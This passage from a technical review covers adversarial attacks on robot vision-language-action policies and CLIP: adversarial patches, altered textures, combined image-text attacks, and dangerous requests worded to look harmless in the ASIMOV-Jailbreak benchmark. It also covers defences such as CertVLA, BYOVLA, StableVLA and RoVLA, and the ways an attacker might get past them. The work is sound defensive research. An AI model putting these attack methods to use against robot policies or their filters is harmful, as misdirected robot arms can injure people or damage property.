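Several wordings of a robot instruction can share one recorded movement, so adding text to the training data is easy. Adding images is harder for both CLIP and robot policies. Pictures generated from a caption alone improved CLIP's robustness only slightly on one dataset and reduced it on another, because they differed too much from the original photographs. For a robot policy, a newly generated scene may also need a different movement from the recorded one.

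### Does robustness carry over between inputs?

An attacker who can alter both images and instructions can also choose to alter only one. If $S(\delta_I,\delta_T)$ is the success rate under a pair of alterations, and 0 stands for no alteration, then

$$\min_{\delta_I,\,\delta_T} S(\delta_I,\delta_T)\;\le\;\min\left\{\min_{\delta_I} S(\delta_I, 0),\;\; \min_{\delta_T} S(0,\delta_T)\right\}$$

A defence that protects only the cameras therefore leaves the policy no safer than its instructions, unless the training also helps there.

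Guo and colleagues found no such benefit from BYOVLA, the method that edits camera images. It raised success by 4.0% on average under visual disturbances and by 0.0% under all others. This is weak evidence about training because BYOVLA leaves the policy unchanged. In the *STRONG-VLA* comparison, however, BYOVLA raised OpenVLA's success from 49.3% to 62.6% when the instruction contained a distracting phrase, though it raised π0's only from 79.2% to 80.1%.

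Training on images can make a policy worse at handling text, as it did with reworded instructions in the *VLA-Retain* experiments. In the RobustVLA ablations, however, training π0 only on disturbed inputs made it slightly more robust to disturbed actions, but training it only on action noise did not help with disturbed inputs.

Waseda and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, testing each version of CLIP against attacks on the image, the caption and both. The table shows how often the models matched an image to a correct caption on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The image-only method is a version of TeCoA adapted to this task.

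| Training | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Combined attack (Co-Attack) | Stronger combined attack (SGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial, images only | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial, images and text | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 56.9% | 37.5% |

Robustness to altered images did not carry over to altered text. Image-only training lowered the score under text attack by 10.7 points. Most of that drop reflects the lower score without an attack, but the model also kept a slightly smaller share of its clean score under text attack, 78% compared with 82% without this training.

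The same training still raised the score under the stronger combined attack from 0.6% to 27.5%, because the image was by far the more vulnerable input. Training on both inputs added another ten points and left the score under image attacks almost unchanged (77.4% and 77.7%). Even then, the combined attacks did more damage than the separate results would suggest. If the image and text attacks had acted independently, the model trained on both inputs would have scored about 67%, but it scored 56.9% under the weaker combined attack and 37.5% under the stronger one.

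## Certified and run-time defences

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model, including one nobody has tried, can change the output by more than a stated amount. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Interval bound propagation gave the person-following robot a certificate, but only for a small network with seven commands. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies the continuous actions of full VLA policies against patches. Its method runs while the robot works and doesn't need access to the policy's parameters.

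### Masks that cover any patch

The attacker can set the pixels inside a square of at most $P$ by $P$ pixels in each camera image to any values. The square may move between queries, which happen whenever the robot needs a new action chunk.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is. CertVLA therefore uses a fixed set of $K$ masks, which are blank squares of side $M$ placed every $s$ pixels. At least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it lies, if

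$$P \le M - s + 1$$

For a patch 38 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image, masks 75 pixels wide, spaced 38 pixels apart, are enough. Five positions in each direction give 25 masks.

If a mask covers the patch, the masked image is the same whether or not the image was attacked. CertVLA applies the masks in pairs so that it doesn't have to identify which mask covers the patch. Let $A_i$ be the action chunk that the policy predicts with mask $i$ alone, called the anchor, and $A_{ij}$ the chunk it predicts with masks $i$ and $j$ together. Whatever the first mask is, one of the second masks covers the patch. An anchor that agrees with $A_{ij}$ for every $j$ therefore also agrees with a prediction that the attacker could not influence.

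PatchCleanser, an earlier defence for image classifiers, uses the same kind of masks as CertVLA and requires the predicted labels to match. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so CertVLA needs a rule for how much they may differ.

### The calibrated region

CertVLA divides each difference by the largest difference possible from the anchor's value, then averages the results over the movements the robot will carry out to get $d$. For example, if the range is −1 to 1, the anchor is 0.30 and the other prediction is 0.17, the scaled difference is 0.13/1.30 = 0.10.

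Some masks change the action more than others even without an attacker. Hiding a corner of the table matters little, while hiding the bowl matters a lot. From clean attempts, Lu and colleagues therefore calculate a normal difference $Q_{ij}$ for each pair of masks, the value that 95% of the observed differences do not exceed. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of a pair is

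$$z_{ij} = \frac{d(A_{ij}, A_i)}{Q_{ij}}$$

A second set of clean attempts determines the tolerance $\kappa$, the highest score allowed. Each attempt gets one number:

$$S = \max_{\text{queries}}\;\min_i\;\max_j\; z_{ij}$$

The formula takes the worst second mask for each anchor, then the best anchor at each query, then the worst query of the attempt, so $S$ is the smallest tolerance at which every query would have an acceptable anchor.

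Conformal calibration, a rank-based statistical method, then sets $\kappa$. With $n$ clean attempts sorted from lowest to highest score, $\kappa$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For 99 attempts and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\kappa$ is the 50th lowest score. If a new clean attempt is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it passes with a probability of at least 50%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores.

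Lu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for their main results, so the calibration guarantees only that half of all clean attempts will pass. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 would raise the guarantee to 90%, but would also raise $\kappa$ and allow larger differences.

### Choosing an action

At each query, CertVLA goes through the anchors in a fixed order:

1. Apply one mask and predict the anchor.
2. Add each second mask in turn, and reject the anchor as soon as a score exceeds $\kappa$.
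3. If all the scores are within $\kappa$, carry out the anchor and mark the query as certified.
4. If no anchor passes, carry out the one with the lowest score so far and mark the query as uncertified.

Suppose there are three masks and $\kappa$ is 1.2. The first anchor scores 0 with its own mask, since repeating a mask changes nothing, but 1.9 with the second mask, which exceeds $\kappa$, so CertVLA rejects it. The second anchor scores 0.7, 0 and 1.1, all below $\kappa$, so the robot carries it out. This movement comes from an image with only one hidden square, which preserves more of the scene than two would.

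With 25 masks, a query takes at least 27 runs of the policy, including one on the unmasked image, and at most 651.

### What the certificate guarantees

If a query is certified, the executed chunk differs by at most $\kappa Q_{ij}$ from what the policy would predict on the clean image with masks $i$ and $j$. This holds for any pattern that fits in the square, including a patch re-optimised against the defence, even if the patch is still visible in the image that produced the chunk.

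But the policy predicts the reference action with two squares of the image hidden, so that action may be wrong. The guarantee is weakest when the patch is next to an important object. The mask that removes a patch beside the bowl may also hide the bowl, so the policy predicts the reference action without seeing where the bowl is. $Q_{ij}$ is then likely to be large too, which gives the attacker more room to change the action.

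If every query is certified, the same limit applies to how far each chunk in the attempt can deviate from the clean prediction for the state the robot had reached. This doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds, because an attacker could push each movement to the edge of its region in the same direction, and the errors would add up, as they did with the constant offset in the RobustVLA tests.

Lu and colleagues guarantee success by adding an assumption called dual-mask rollout correctness, under which the task succeeds in every attempt whose chunks all stay within their regions. The assumption is very close to the conclusion it is meant to support, and no finite number of trials could confirm it.

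An attacker may also be able to prevent certification. The attacker can't affect the anchor whose mask covers the patch, because none of its predictions involve an attacked pixel, so certification can't fail if that anchor would pass on the clean image. But the calibration only concerns whether some anchor passes, and the attacker may be able to make that one fail. A certified rate measured under one attack is therefore not a lower bound for all attacks, whereas an image classifier's certified accuracy usually is.

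### Recovery and certification in the tests

Lu and colleagues report two success rates with the defence. The first counts all successful attempts, and the second counts only successes in which every query was certified. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, for patches and for altered object textures.

| Policy | Patch, succeeded | Patch, succeeded and certified | Texture, succeeded | Texture, succeeded and certified |
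|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

With patches, every successful attempt by OpenVLA-OFT was certified. OpenVLA did well only after fine-tuning on images with two masks, so the defence required training for that policy. Textures were hardest on the Long suite, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 40% of attempts and π0.5 in 90%.

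The gap between the two rates is large for π0, possibly because π0 starts each prediction from random noise. Unless all the checks reuse the same noise, predictions from nearly identical images can differ, for example by taking different good routes around an obstacle.

The 94% is surprisingly high for $\alpha = 0.5$. The ranking argument implies that only about half of clean attempts should pass, and there is no obvious reason for attacked ones to pass more often. The test attempts must have been easier to certify than the calibration attempts, perhaps because the calibration set was small or unrepresentative. The limit on each certified action holds for any $\kappa$, but $\alpha$ is evidently a poor predictor of how many attempts will pass.

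In some of their tests, Lu and colleagues certified patches up to 38 pixels wide. That certificate would not cover the EDPA patches, which were 50 pixels wide. Certifying larger patches with masks of the same size lowered both rates.

The group tested CertVLA on a real Piper arm, using π0.5 for a pick-and-place task with ten trials per condition. The policy succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with the patch and CertVLA. The difference between four and six could easily be due to chance. Three of the six successes with CertVLA were certified at every query. In the other three, the robot carried out at least one movement without a guarantee.

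### Why every query is a demanding standard

An attempt is certified only if every query in it is certified. If each query independently has a 99% chance of being certified, a policy that needs a new prediction at each of 520 steps would have 0.5% of its attempts certified. A policy that carries out eight movements per query needs only 65 queries and would have 52% certified.

Calibration on whole attempts partly compensates for this. A longer attempt has more chances to produce a high score, so calibrating on long tasks produces a larger tolerance. More attempts then pass, but each certificate allows a larger error. This may be why the certified rate does not fall steadily with task length. Under patches, π0's certified rate was 66% on Long and 36% on Spatial.

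Each check finishes before the robot moves, so the robot could also stop at an uncertified query and call for help. With $\alpha = 0.5$, however, the calibration would allow up to half of ordinary attempts to end that way.

### Repainting distracting regions

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, which also tests how the action changes when part of the image changes, but uses the result to decide which parts of the image to edit. The language model GPT-4o first lists the objects and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the task, and a second model finds their outlines. BYOVLA then blurs each irrelevant object and compares the policy's movements before and after. If they differ by more than 2 mm on average, an image editor paints over the object. For backgrounds, BYOVLA adds noise instead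 of blur and changes the colour if the average difference exceeds 1 mm.

In trials with a real robot arm, OpenVLA put an aubergine in a pot every time in a tidy scene, but irrelevant objects or a new background lowered its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA raised it by 20–25%. With irrelevant objects present, BYOVLA also restored the original 67% success rate of Octo, a smaller policy. Painting over every irrelevant object did not restore it, probably because the editing made the image look unfamiliar.

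The editing took about two seconds with Octo, which otherwise makes 13 predictions a second, and the GPT-4o request added up to three seconds. Hancock and colleagues mostly did this once, at the start of each attempt, which is enough only if the scene stays still. Guo and colleagues report that RobustVLA runs 50.6 times as fast. CertVLA could be slower still. OpenVLA makes six predictions a second, according to Hancock and colleagues, so 27 runs would take 4.5 seconds and 651 would take nearly two minutes, although running them in parallel would help.

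The BYOVLA trials used ordinary kitchen items and did not test attacks. BYOVLA might well remove a printed patch, because the patch is an irrelevant region that strongly affects the policy. But GPT-4o would have to list the patch and the second model would have to outline it, and an attacker could design the patch to mislead either model. CertVLA avoids this weakness because it does not need to find the patch.

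### StableVLA and RoVLA

Two methods from May 2026 change the policy itself, and only one of them includes an inner maximisation.

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses none. It replaces the layers connecting the visual encoder to the language model. The new module measures which of the encoder's output channels vary together across the image, and gives less weight to those that vary independently, as random noise tends to. An ordinary connection runs alongside the module to preserve fine detail. The printed formula for the weights omits a threshold that appears in the derivation, so it would give unrelated channels a weight of one half.

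Training included only mild cropping and colour changes. On LIBERO with the most severe noise, blur, weather effects and image compression, the policy averaged 67% success, compared with 40% for VLA-Adapter, on which it is based. The two had about the same success rate on clean images. Under strong blur, the policy's success rate on the Object suite was only 2.4%.

Fu and colleagues also smeared oil on a real robot's camera lens or put a plastic cover over it. With the cover, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place trials, StableVLA in 60% and VLA-Adapter in 20%, though StableVLA's success rate fell the least from its clean result. None of these tests involved an attacker. An optimised patch may also get through the filter, since it can produce patterns that vary together as those of a real object do.

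Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RoVLA*, do use an inner search, but it is very short and doesn't maximise the action error. RoVLA has a flow-matching action head. On the straight path from one noise sample to one demonstration, the correct velocity is the same at every $\tau$, so the method penalises differences between the predictions at two values:

$$L_{\text{EC}} = \lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau_1}, o) - v_\theta(A^{\tau_2}, o)\rVert^2$$

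The search takes one gradient step that increases this difference, changing the encoder's image vectors and the robot's measured state, not the pixels. The policy then learns to predict the same velocities as it did before the change, as well as the demonstrated velocity.

A large difference isn't always an error, though. When two routes are possible, the best prediction near $\tau = 0$ is an average of both, while near $\tau = 1$ it follows one of them. The search also takes a tiny step, of length at most 0.01, which would change image vectors with a combined length of 10 by at most 0.1%.

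On LIBERO-Plus, adding the search and its loss raised success from 78.2% to 79.0% without reworded instructions, and from 80.5% to 82.0% with them (the full method). Adding only the reworded instructions raised it more, from 78.2% to 80.5%. Luo and colleagues did not use optimised attacks in these tests, so the results don't measure how well the search protects against them.

### What a robot-model developer publishes

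The adversarial tests Google DeepMind has described for its robot models mainly concern instructions. In November 2026, it released Gemini Robotics 2.5 together with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of dangerous requests worded to look harmless. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the language model that supervises the robot resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for its predecessor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, on 1,500 prompts, and neither article explains the difference. These results are not evidence that the robot would resist a printed patch, which can misdirect its arm even when the requested task is safe.

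Google DeepMind (2026) describes red-teaming Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs on the robot itself. This deliberate search for failures tracked collisions, quality of movement and performance in unfamiliar conditions. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends adding separate controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The July announcement of Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) also describes a safe stop when a person comes too close. These safety layers can limit the harm from a misled policy, but they do not make the policy itself more robust, and a layer that relies on the same cameras may be open to the same attack.

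The two news articles on Gemini Robotics 2.5 don't mention adversarial training on altered images, but short articles might well leave it out. Only publications from Physical Intelligence, which develops the π models, and NVIDIA, which develops GR00T, could show whether those companies use adversarial training or testing.
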